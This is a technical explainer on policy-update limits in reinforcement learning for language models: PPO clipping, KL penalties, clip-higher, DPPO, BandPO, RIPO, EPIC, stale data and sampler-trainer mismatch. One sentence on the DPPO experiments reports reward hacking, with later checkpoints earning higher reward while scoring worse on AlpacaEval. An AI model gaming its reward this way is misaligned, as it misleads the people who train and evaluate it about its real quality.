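Schulman and colleagues chose clipping as their main method after testing eleven settings on the seven simulated robotics tasks. The scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, and they can fall below 0.

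| Limit on the update | Setting | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping | ε = 0.2 | **0.82** |
| Clipping | ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | strength 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Fixed KL penalty | strength 1 | 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | strength 3 | 0.72 |
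| Fixed KL penalty | strength 10 | 0.69 |

Both KL penalties in this table measure distance from the old policy. There was no reference model in these experiments.

The evidence for limiting updates is much stronger than the evidence for clipping in particular. The best clip range beat the best adaptive penalty by 0.08, but scores for the three clip ranges differed by up to 0.12. At ε = 0.3, clipping did slightly worse than four of the seven penalty settings. Each score is an average of only 21 runs, and the paper does not report how much the runs varied.

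The results also give little evidence that a fixed penalty is inadequate. The best fixed strength scored 0.72, compared with 0.74 for the best adaptive target, and raising the fixed strength from 1 to 10 barely changed the score. The adaptive version might still be more useful on a new problem where nobody knows a good strength, but this experiment did not test that.

Colletti and Holzinger repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer versions of these tasks and five runs per setting. On three simulated robots, the two penalties did about as well as clipping, allowing for the large spread between runs. The gaps were much wider on the two most complex robots. On the four-legged Ant, clipping averaged 2,193 points, the adaptive penalty 159 and the fixed penalty 16. On Humanoid, clipping averaged 660, the adaptive penalty 553 and the fixed penalty 342.

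Colletti and Holzinger argue that a single penalty strength cannot restrain the few samples that move too far without also holding back all the others. That is plausible, but their experiment does not establish it. They tuned the settings on three easier tasks, so the penalties may have had the wrong strength for Ant and Humanoid. The only penalty they tested with a separate strength for each sample had the same gradient as clipping, so it got the same scores.

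With ε = 0.2, PPO also beat the earlier algorithms tested in the 2017 paper, including TRPO, on almost all the robotics tasks. The Atari results were less clear. Over all of training, PPO had the highest average score on 30 of 49 games, against 18 for a more complicated algorithm called ACER. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led on 28 games and PPO on 19, so PPO's advantage was mostly that it learned faster.

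Later work attributes part of PPO's lead over TRPO to implementation details other than the clipped objective. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), cited in ICLR Blog Track, gave both algorithms the same implementation details and found that the clipped objective performed about as well as TRPO's. Clipping is still more practical because it achieves this without TRPO's computationally demanding second-order calculations.

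## Does clipping keep the new policy close to the old one?

Clipping keeps the new policy only loosely close to the old one. Once a sample's probability ratio has moved far enough in the rewarded direction, clipping switches off that sample's gradient, but the ratio can still move further for other reasons. The new policy usually stays near the old one, partly because developers use low learning rates and take few steps on each batch.

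*EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a newer form of clipping, shows that if the ratio of every possible action stayed within ε of 1, the KL divergence in every state would be at most about ε²/2. For a clip range of 0.2, that is a strict limit of about 0.02 nats. PPO can't guarantee this limit because clipping affects only the actions in the batch, and only by removing their gradient.

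### How ratios pass the limit

A single step can carry a ratio past the limit. The toy policy's ninth step did so slightly, and a higher learning rate would have taken it much further. Many optimisers also use momentum, so they keep moving the weights in the direction of recent steps even after the gradient is zero.

Once a good action's probability ratio rises above the clipping limit, the gradient from that sample is zero, so the sample stops pushing the ratio up but doesn't bring it back down.

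Other samples can then push the ratio further, because they share the same weights. Suppose a model uses the same phrase in two contexts, with a probability of 50% in one and 90% in the other. The phrase is a good choice in both, and raising a single weight increases its log-odds by the same amount in each. In the 50% context, the ratio reaches 1.2 when the probability reaches 60%, and that sample's gradient becomes zero. In the 90% context, the probability can't exceed 100%, so the ratio can't exceed 1.11 and clipping never applies. That sample therefore keeps raising the weight. When the phrase's probability has risen from 90% to 98.8% in that context, it has risen from 50% to 90% in the other, and the ratio there is 1.8. The average KL divergence from the old policy across the two contexts is then 0.32 nats, more than 30 times the limit that TRPO used.

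Two samples rarely push a real network in exactly the same direction, but researchers have seen the same effect in real networks. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared PPO with TRPO in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) and tracked the ratios while PPO trained a simulated humanoid robot. The largest ratios consistently exceeded the clip limit, although the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed small. Colletti and Holzinger cite a related study by Ilyas and colleagues, which found that auxiliary features of the code, rather than clipping, kept the policy near the old one.

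Wang, He and Tan (2019) proved in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that if a step along the gradient of the whole batch would still raise an already clipped ratio, a small step will push that ratio further past its limit. They proposed two changes. One, called rollback, makes the objective slope downwards beyond the limit, so that the sample's gradient pulls its ratio back. The other uses the KL divergence in each state, instead of the ratio, to decide when to clip. They tested their method mainly on simulated robots, but researchers working on language models have since returned to both ideas.

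Simple Policy Optimization, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, achieves a similar pull with a smooth penalty. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*. For each sample, the objective is

$$r_t\hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(r_t-1)^2$$

For a good action, this objective peaks at a ratio of exactly $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, its gradient is half as strong as the unclipped objective's at a ratio of 1.1 and zero at 1.2. Beyond that the gradient reverses, and at 1.3 it pulls the ratio back with half the strength of the unclipped gradient. This supplies the pull that clipping lacks, but the objective still uses the ratio to measure how far the policy has moved.

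### Why the ratio misjudges rare tokens

The ratio measures relative change, so a small change in a rare token's probability can affect it more than a large change in a common token's probability. The table compares a good token that has become more likely with a bad token that has become less likely. The KL divergence is calculated on the assumption that the probabilities of all other tokens stay in the same proportion to one another.

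| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| New probability | 0.0013 | 0.75 |
| Probability ratio | 1.30 | 0.83 |
| Probability moved | 0.0003 | 0.15 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.00004 | 0.072 |
| Does a clip range of 0.2 stop the gradient? | Yes | No |

Clipping stops the update to the rare token but not the common one, even though the common token's change moves 500 times as much probability and causes about 1,900 times the KL divergence. This may not matter much in an environment with only a few actions, but a language model chooses from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given point.

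Qi and colleagues explain the mismatch using total variation, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. It equals half the average distance of the ratio from 1, when the old policy chooses the actions:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|r(a)-1|\,\big]$$

PPO measures $|r-1|$ only for the token the model sampled, so Qi and colleagues describe clipping as a limit on a noisy, one-sample estimate of the divergence.

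The common token above shows how noisy this estimate can be. Suppose its probability falls from 90% to 75%, and the probability of everything else rises from 10% to 25%. The total variation is 0.15 whichever token the model sampled. Nine times out of ten, the sample is the common token and $|r-1|$ is 0.17, which is within the clip range. One time in ten, it is another token and $|r-1|$ is 1.5, which is outside the range. These values average to 0.30, twice the total variation, but PPO uses each sample's own ratio, not the average, to decide whether to clip it.

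### Clip-higher and entropy collapse

The first widely used remedy, clip-higher, raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower limit at 0.8. Yu and colleagues introduced it in *DAPO* (2025), a system for training language models on mathematics.

Clip-higher was meant to prevent entropy collapse. Entropy measures how varied a policy's choices are. A policy that picks between two tokens with equal probability has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and one that picks the same token 99% of the time has an entropy of 0.06. When entropy collapses, the model gives nearly the same answer every time it tries a problem, so it rarely discovers a better method. Under GRPO, a group of identical answers also has no effect on the update.

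Clipping can lower the policy's entropy. The upper limit stops good tokens from becoming more likely, which mostly affects rare ones. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found that clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy, while clipping at the lower limit raises it. With equal limits on both sides, entropy falls overall, even when the rewards are random.

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* that clip-higher changes too little. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token's probability can rise from 1% to 1.2%, and raising the limit to 1.28 allows only 1.28%. The higher limit also gives more room to tokens that are already likely. A token at 80% could previously rise to 96%, and can now rise to 100%.

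This somewhat overstates the problem, because a token can overshoot its limit, as the previous examples showed, and the limit resets with every batch, so the changes compound. A token that rises by the full 20% each time goes from 1% to over 50% in 22 batches. At 28% each time, it needs only 16. However, the model has to keep sampling the token, which is much less certain at a probability of 1% than at 80%.

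In the BandPO experiments, Li and colleagues trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on three sets of competition mathematics problems, repeating each experiment three times. Clip-higher raised average accuracy by between 2 and 3 percentage points for three of the models and lowered it by 0.7 points for the fourth. When the 3-billion-parameter model was trained with plain clipping, about 60% of all tokens clipped during the first 50 updates had a probability below 20% and had hit the upper limit. Entropy fell rapidly over the same period. This is consistent with clipping causing the fall but does not prove it, since reinforcement learning also tends to lower entropy by making successful answers more likely.

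Raising the limit can instead make the policy's entropy too high. When Cai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, its entropy fell almost to zero under GRPO and grew uncontrollably under DAPO. Qi and colleagues also saw excessive entropy with clip-higher in all five of their large experiments. A policy with very high entropy chooses too many unlikely tokens, which can ruin a long answer.

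### Limiting the probability moved

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), by Qi and colleagues, replaces PPO's ratio test with a direct measure of divergence. It removes a sample's gradient when the divergence exceeds a threshold δ and the sample would push the policy further from the old one. Like PPO, it keeps the gradient when the sample would bring the policy back.

Calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so DPPO usually treats the choice as having only two outcomes, the sampled token and everything else. The total variation is then just the change in the sampled token's probability:

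$$D = |\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)|$$

The two-outcome measure takes almost no computation, because PPO already has both probabilities. Strictly, DPPO compares the current policy with the behaviour policy, which can differ slightly from the trainer's copy of the old one. The measure can miss changes among the other tokens, so Qi and colleagues also tried a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately, but it performed about the same.

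They first tested whether policy updates need a limit when the learning rate is as low as 10⁻⁶. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable method should have reached nearly 100% accuracy. Methods without a limit eventually collapsed, while DPPO remained stable and came close to a perfect score.

A very small share of the updates caused the instability. Qi and colleagues started from a method with no limit and blocked only updates that lowered the probability of a token in a bad answer after that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These made up no more than 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them kept training stable. Raising the threshold to 0.8 left training unstable.

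This is good evidence that some limit is needed, but it does not show that the ratio is the wrong measure. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, which is well outside the usual clip range. Ordinary clipping against the same policy would therefore block these updates too.

Qi and colleagues tested the rare-token problem directly. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and clip-higher, then repeated the run without clipping tokens whose probability was below 10%. The second run learned substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept entropy high but brought little improvement. Removing only the lower limit made early learning much faster, but entropy later collapsed and performance fell. Removing both limits worked best, which fits poorly with the reasoning behind clip-higher, since that method loosens only the upper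 limit.

Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in another model. Many were numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which can mark a step in an argument. They conclude that clipping interferes with tokens that are important for reasoning. But the lists also include "the", "to" and the comma, so clipping is not limited to reasoning words.

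In the five large experiments, which used models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with clip-higher and reached higher final scores. GRPO collapsed in one of them. DPPO also did better with a learned reward model, as measured by AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers. After adjusting for answer length, a 4-billion-parameter model won 59% of comparisons before training, 77% after GRPO and 81% after DPPO. These scores are from early in training. Later versions of the model earned higher rewards but did worse on the benchmark, so a better limit on each update did not prevent reward hacking.

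### What other replacements limit

DPPO is one of several methods that set limits according to how likely a token was under the old policy.

- **BandPO** starts from a maximum KL divergence and calculates how far one token's probability could move without exceeding it. The calculation assumes that all other tokens keep their relative proportions, which gives the token as much room as possible.
- **Riemannian Isometric Policy Optimization (RIPO)**, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, limits an approximation of each token's contribution to the KL divergence. This allows the ratio to differ from 1 by up to $\sqrt{\delta/p}$, where $p$ is the old probability.

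This table shows how far a token's probability can move before each method stops rewarding further movement. The ranges follow from the formulas and the settings used in the main experiments.

| Method | What it limits | Token at 1% | Token at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clipping, ε = 0.2 | Ratio | 0.8% to 1.2% | 72% to 100% |
| Clip-higher, 0.2 and 0.28 | Ratio, with a higher upper limit | 0.8% to 1.28% | 72% to 100% |
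| DPPO, δ = 0.2 | Probability moved | 0% to 21% | 70% to 100% |
| BandPO, δ = 0.05 | KL divergence | Nearly 0% to 7.8% | 78% to 97% |
| RIPO, δ = 0.05 | Approximate contribution to KL divergence | 0% to 3.2% | 69% to 100% |

All three newer methods let the rare token change much more than plain clipping does, but only BandPO is stricter with the common token. This is surprising, because one argument against the ratio is that it lets common tokens change too much. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token that falls from 99% to 80%. The version of DPPO in the table would not stop this fall either, because the change of 0.19 is below its threshold of 0.2. At that threshold, DPPO is never stricter than a clip range of 0.2, whatever the token's probability, and neither is RIPO at its default setting. A second version of DPPO, which limits the two-outcome KL divergence to 0.05 nats, would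 stop the fall, and it also beat GRPO.

Most of the evidence therefore supports loosening the limits on rare tokens, and RIPO's results do too. With its default setting, RIPO scored 43.8% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, compared with 31.7% for GRPO. It scored 40.8% with a stricter setting of 0.02, which does tighten the limits for tokens with probabilities above 50%.

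BandPO provides the best test of whether common tokens need tighter limits. Li and colleagues loosened its upper limit for common tokens to match clip-higher and changed nothing else. Average accuracy fell for all four models, by 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points, which suggests that the tighter limit has a modest benefit. Raising or lowering δ, which sets how strict the whole method is, also reduced average accuracy in the two models where they tried it.

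Yao and colleagues, some of whom also worked on DPPO, combined its measure of distance with the pull-back from Simple Policy Optimization. Their method, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), multiplies the usual gradient of a sample that is moving away from the old policy by

$$1 - \frac{D}{\delta}$$

where $D$ is again the change in the sampled token's probability. With δ = 0.2, a good token whose probability has risen by 0.1 gets half the usual push. At 0.2 the push is zero, and at 0.3 it has reversed, so the sample pulls the probability back towards the limit. DPPO would give the full push until 0.2 and nothing afterwards. Yao and colleagues report more stable and efficient training across several model sizes. They also found that adding an ordinary KL or total-variation penalty could work less well, because the gradient of such a penalty depends on the ratio again.

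All of these methods still treat each token separately. They leave out the change in probability of the text before it, the same error that made TRPO's surrogate overestimate the model that apologised too often. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.02, every ratio is well within the clip range, but the whole answer is about 20,000 times as likely as it was under the old policy.

EPIC addresses this by limiting the product of the ratios up to each token. The limit loosens as the text gets longer, because small changes add up over a long answer. Li and colleagues compared EPIC with other methods on a 30-billion-parameter model, with eight updates per batch. The scores are average accuracy on four mathematics competitions over three runs.

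| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% |
| RIPO | 33.0% |
| DAPO | 35.5% |
| EPIC | 39.3% |

RIPO scored below DAPO in the EPIC experiments, but in those by Cai and colleagues it beat DAPO on all four models, in one case by 38.5% to 30.6%. The two papers share several authors, so unfamiliarity with RIPO is unlikely to explain the difference. The ranking probably depends on the model and the training set-up. The EPIC scores are also all somewhat optimistic, because each method's results come from the point in training where its average on the same four competitions was highest. It is too early to call any of these replacements the best.

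### The case for plain clipping

Plain clipping is simple because it only compares each token's ratio with two fixed numbers. BandPO with a KL limit has to solve an equation numerically for each token, although Li and colleagues note that a table of precomputed limits would avoid most of this computation. Computation is a weaker argument against DPPO, because its two-outcome version needs only slightly more of it than PPO does.

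Limiting the ratio itself also helps prevent very noisy updates. Each sample's gradient is multiplied by its ratio, so a token whose probability rises from 0.01% to 1% has 100 times its original weight, even though little probability has moved. A few such samples can dominate a batch. Plain clipping removes good tokens like this one from the gradient, so the policy learns less from them. The alternatives still need a similar limit. Qi and colleagues capped the weight at 5 in their large experiments, and Cai and colleagues also used an outer limit of 10 on the ratio.

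Plain clipping often works well enough, too. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, GRPO with plain clipping raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics competitions from 11.5% to 28.5%. RIPO raised it to 38.5%, so GRPO achieved well over half of RIPO's improvement. The gap was much smaller when they used PPO with a value network to train models on easier school mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 91.7% with plain clipping, 90.8% with clip-higher and 93.5% with RIPO's limits.

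Developers have not settled on a replacement. According to Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, two large models released in 2026, still used GRPO with clipping on individual tokens. Others, including Ling-2.6, used GSPO, which clips a single ratio for the whole answer. The right size for the limit is also uncertain. DeepSeek trained its earlier R1 model with a clip range of 10, which hardly restricts the ratio.

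## How often should the old policy be refreshed?

In plain PPO, the current policy replaces the old one after every batch. This schedule is part of the algorithm, because the probability ratio can correct for outdated data only if the old policy is the one that generated that data.

Refreshing the old policy too early or too late would stop the probability ratio from correcting for the difference between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. If the software replaced the old policy after every gradient step while still working through the same batch, every ratio would return to 1, so clipping would never apply and the updates would be plain policy-gradient steps on outdated data. If the old policy stayed in place while a newer policy generated the next batch, some ratios would be outside the clip range before the first update.

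Developers can still choose how many gradient steps to take on each batch. In newer systems they can also choose how old the data may be.

### Updates per batch

With one update per batch, the data match the current policy exactly and clipping has no effect. More updates per batch make better use of data that are slow to generate. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating answers took about 70% of the training time for a 32-billion-parameter model. A second pass over every batch would therefore have doubled the number of updates and added at most 30% to the training time.

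Refreshing the old policy less often makes the data stale, and the ratio corrects only for changes in the policy's actions, not for changes in the states it reaches.

The number of updates per batch varies widely. The 2017 robot experiments used 320. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) trained PPO on video games with three passes over eight minibatches, or 24 updates. Language models usually get fewer. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) split 1,024 answers into four minibatches and used each answer once, which gave four updates.

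Even four updates can be too many for ordinary clipping. In an experiment with four updates per batch, the reward rose and then collapsed under PPO but stayed stable under DPPO. The experiment used the same 1,460 solvable mathematics problems as the earlier DPPO test.

Hilton and colleagues recommend starting with a single pass and watching the clip fraction. If clipping affects much less than 1% of samples, a larger batch between refreshes will probably help. If it affects much more than 10% with one pass, or 20% with several, the learning rate is often too high.

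### Clipping limits the pace of change

Each refresh moves the clip range along with the policy, which is why the rare token described earlier could keep rising from batch to batch. Probabilities can also keep falling this way, because clipping slows the fall but doesn't stop it. If an action starts with a probability of 50% and turns out to be a bad choice in every batch, a clip range of 0.2 sets the lower limit at 40% for the first batch, 32% for the second and 0.6% for the twentieth.

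How fast the policy can change depends on how often the old policy is refreshed as well as on the clip range, ε. Hilton and colleagues normally ran 256 copies of a game for 256 steps each, so a batch contained 65,536 steps. With only one copy, a batch contains 256 steps, so the old policy is refreshed 256 times as often for the same amount of data, and the same clip range would restrain the policy much less.

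### The old policy's two jobs

Hilton and colleagues wanted training to behave the same way at different batch sizes. They noticed that PPO uses the old policy for two separate purposes. The first is to correct for how the data were generated, which only works correctly with the behaviour policy. The second is to limit how far each update moves the new policy, and any recent policy can serve as the reference for that.

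Their decoupled objective uses a different policy for each job:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{behav}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\min\Big(r_t\hat A_t,\;\text{clip}(r_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ is the behaviour policy and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a recent snapshot, which the paper calls the proximal policy. $r_t$ is still the probability ratio between the current policy $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$. If $\pi_{\text{behav}}$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are the same, the fraction in front is 1 and the formula is ordinary PPO. If they differ and clipping is inactive, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ cancels, leaving $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{behav}}$, the correct weight for the sampled action.

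If a good token had a probability of 10% when the behaviour policy generated it, 15% at the start of the current update and 16% now, its correct weight is 1.6 (16% divided by 10%).

| Policy used as the old policy | Ratio that clipping checks | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy for both jobs | 1.6 | 0, because clipping applies |
| Recent policy for both jobs | 1.07 | 1.07 |
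| One policy for each job (decoupled) | 1.07 | 1.6 |

The first choice wastes the sample even though the current update has barely changed the token's probability, while the second keeps the sample but gives it too little weight.

Hilton and colleagues tested the three choices by running PPO on 16 video games with four random seeds, storing each batch for a fixed number of iterations before training on it. Using the recent policy for both roles made training highly unstable even when the data were only slightly stale. Using the behaviour policy for both also hurt performance, but less severely. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data were about eight iterations old, which is more than 500,000 game steps.

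"Batch size-invariance for policy optimization" concludes that PPO can move any distance from the policy that generated the data (the behaviour policy), as long as it stays close to some recent policy. The paper's results support this except when the data is very stale, in which case staying close to the behaviour policy made training more stable. That exception fits the theory behind TRPO, since weights on individual actions do not correct for the different states that an outdated policy visited.

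They used a moving average of the policy's weights as the anchor, which avoids storing a copy from every step. After each gradient step, the average moves about 11% of the way towards the current policy, so it reflects weights from about eight steps earlier on average. This anchor is separate from the moving-average reference model used in some language-model runs. In a test on phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO, they got similar results with one copy of a game and with 256 by keeping the anchor's age, measured in game steps, constant and adjusting settings such as the learning rate.

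The moving average also helped a little at the normal batch size. It improved the final score on all eight games not used for tuning, but added 30% to PPO's computation, not counting the computation needed to run the games.

### Training on answers from earlier versions

Stale data are common in language-model training because some answers take much longer to generate than others. If training waits for the longest answer in each batch, many processors sit idle. Asynchronous systems avoid this by generating answers and training at the same time on separate processors, so the model has often changed by the time an answer is ready.

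*AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and uses the decoupled objective. It assigns three-quarters of its processors to generation. When new weights arrive, the generators pause, load them and continue their unfinished answers, so a single answer may contain tokens from several versions of the model. The objective still works because it needs only the probability with which each token was sampled.

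AReaL uses the weights from just before each training step as the old policy, because a moving average would take too much computing power and memory for models of this size. The trainer calculates the token probabilities under those weights when the batch arrives. The old policy is therefore recent even when older weights generated the data.

A setting called η limits staleness. The system accepts a new generation request only if

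$$\left\lfloor \frac{N_r - 1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where $N_r$ is the number of answers requested so far, $B$ the number in a batch and $i$ the number of the current model version. Generation can therefore run at most η batches ahead of the batch that the trainer needs next. At η = 0, the system waits for fresh data, as ordinary PPO does.

Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 250 steps at each limit. The accuracy figures below are for AIME 2024.

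| Maximum staleness (η) | Plain PPO | Decoupled objective | Tokens trained on per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | – | 129,000 |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42.1% | 269,000 |
| 2 | 40.0% | 41.8% | 357,000 |
| 4 | 23.3% | 42.2% | 357,000 |
| 8 | 35.7% | 41.0% | 372,000 |
| 16 | 35.8% | 38.7% | 382,000 |
| No limit | 34.0% | 36.9% | 397,000 |

Most of the speed gain comes from allowing data to be up to two versions old. Raising the limit from 2 to 8 adds only 4% to the speed, and the decoupled objective loses about one percentage point of accuracy, or five with no limit. Plain PPO does worse at 4 than at 8 or 16, which suggests that individual runs vary a lot and that differences of a point or two are weak evidence. The advantage of decoupling from η = 4 upwards is more convincing because it also appears on three other sets of mathematics problems.

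In full training runs, AReaL trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in 14.8 hours, compared with 41.0 hours for a synchronous version of the same system. Accuracy was almost the same, at 42.2% for AReaL and 42.0% for the synchronous version. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained on programming, the time fell from 51.1 hours to 31.1 and accuracy from 61.2% to 61.0%.

Staleness can stay low without an explicit limit. *Laminar* (2025), a paper on another asynchronous system, reports that the current model was typically fewer than three versions ahead by the time an answer was finished. Finished answers also become staler while they wait for the trainer. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes a method that measures the delays from generation and waiting, and rejects the stalest answers. The method improved accuracy over unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the speed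 gain.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Data may not match the old policy even when they come from the same weights. Most systems generate answers with fast inference software, such as vLLM, and calculate gradients with separate training software, such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the two can assign very different probabilities to the same token. In extreme cases, one gave a probability of 1 and the other 0.

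The main cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum is rounded back to 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The two programs group their sums differently and sometimes use different precision. Small errors can then grow as they pass through the network's layers.

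*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model. The inference software continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training software gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line. Most other tokens in the sentence had nearly identical probabilities in both programs.

The researchers then built an inference program that matched the trainer exactly and compared it with vLLM. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with REINFORCE and one update per batch, so there was no staleness. With vLLM, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.3% to 6.7% after step 280. With the matching program, accuracy reached 53.4%. Since nothing else differed, this is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a run.

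PPO and GRPO do not solve the problem by themselves. If the trainer recalculates the old policy's probabilities, every ratio starts at 1, as it should, but nothing corrects for how the sampler chose the tokens. If the trainer instead uses the sampler's recorded probabilities, some ratios are outside the clip range before the policy has changed. The researchers tried both with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With matching software, the average training reward stayed around 0.93. Without it, the reward eventually fell to almost zero with recalculated probabilities and to about 0.4 with recorded ones. In the run with recalculated probabilities, the measured KL divergence from the old policy looked normal while the reward was falling, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem.

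### Truncated importance weights

Yao and colleagues proposed keeping the recalculated probabilities for clipping and multiplying each token's term by a separate weight:

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{trainer}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{sampler}}(a_t \mid s_t)},\; C\right)$$

This weight is the fraction at the front of the decoupled objective, capped at $C$. The behaviour policy is now the sampler's version of the model. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 20% and the trainer gives it 30%, the weight is 1.5. If the probabilities are 1% and 40%, the uncapped weight is 40, and setting $C = 2$ reduces it to 2. Without the cap, a few such tokens could dominate the update. The cap reduces noise but makes the correction less accurate.

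Yao and colleagues found that these weights improved the training of a 32-billion-parameter model but made little difference to a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose two sets of probabilities were already close. In the comparison with matching software, the weights gave results close to those without any mismatch when combined with a rule that rejects whole answers if their mismatch is too large. But *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports experiments in which such corrections only delayed a collapse.

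The weights also correct for rounding errors better than for old data. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested the two problems separately on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. One sampler used low-precision 8-bit numbers, and the other kept its initial parameters for all 40 training steps. The table gives accuracy on number puzzles after training, up from 8.2% at the start.

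| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncated importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Weights and score centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| Up-to-date sampler at normal precision | 46.5% | 46.5% |

Score centring subtracts the average weight update that the sampler's tokens would produce if they all had the same advantage. That average would be zero if the sampler and trainer assigned the same probabilities to tokens. PPO probably failed with the stale sampler because it used the recent policy for both purposes, which also made training unstable in the video games.

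Li and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to how each error changes over time. Rounding errors stay about the same size throughout training, while the gap between a stale sampler and the trainer grows with every update. The bias that remains after correction also affects the next update, which can widen the gap further.

They therefore propose refreshing the sampler when the weights become too uneven. Their measure is the effective sample size, which as a share of $N$ samples is

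$$\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}$$

Ten samples with equal importance weights have an effective sample size of ten, or a share of 1. If nine have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 6, the share falls to 0.5, so the ten samples are worth about five equally weighted ones. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training with truncated importance weights stayed on course until this share fell below one half at step 11. Refreshing the sampler at that threshold, together with clipping and score centring, prevented the collapses that occurred without the refresh. The experiments were short and used small models, so one half may not be the right threshold for larger runs.

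## What does a penalty towards a reference model add to clipping?

Clipping limits how fast a policy changes, but not how far it moves over a whole run. The rare token described earlier, rising by a factor of 1.2 with each batch, goes from a probability of 0.01 to 0.38 after 20 batches. If the other tokens keep their relative proportions, even the last and largest step, from 0.32 to 0.38, has a KL divergence of only about 0.009 nats, which TRPO's limit of 0.01 would have allowed. By then, the policy's divergence from its starting point is 1.1 nats.

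A penalty towards a fixed reference model charges for that total distance.

### The penalised objective

Let $R(x,y)$ be the reward for a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The penalised objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The strength β sets the price of moving away. At β = 0.1, each nat of divergence cancels 0.1 of reward.

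This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in a few steps. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's answers, so the objective is the average of $R - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - R/\beta$. Now define a new policy

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

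With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

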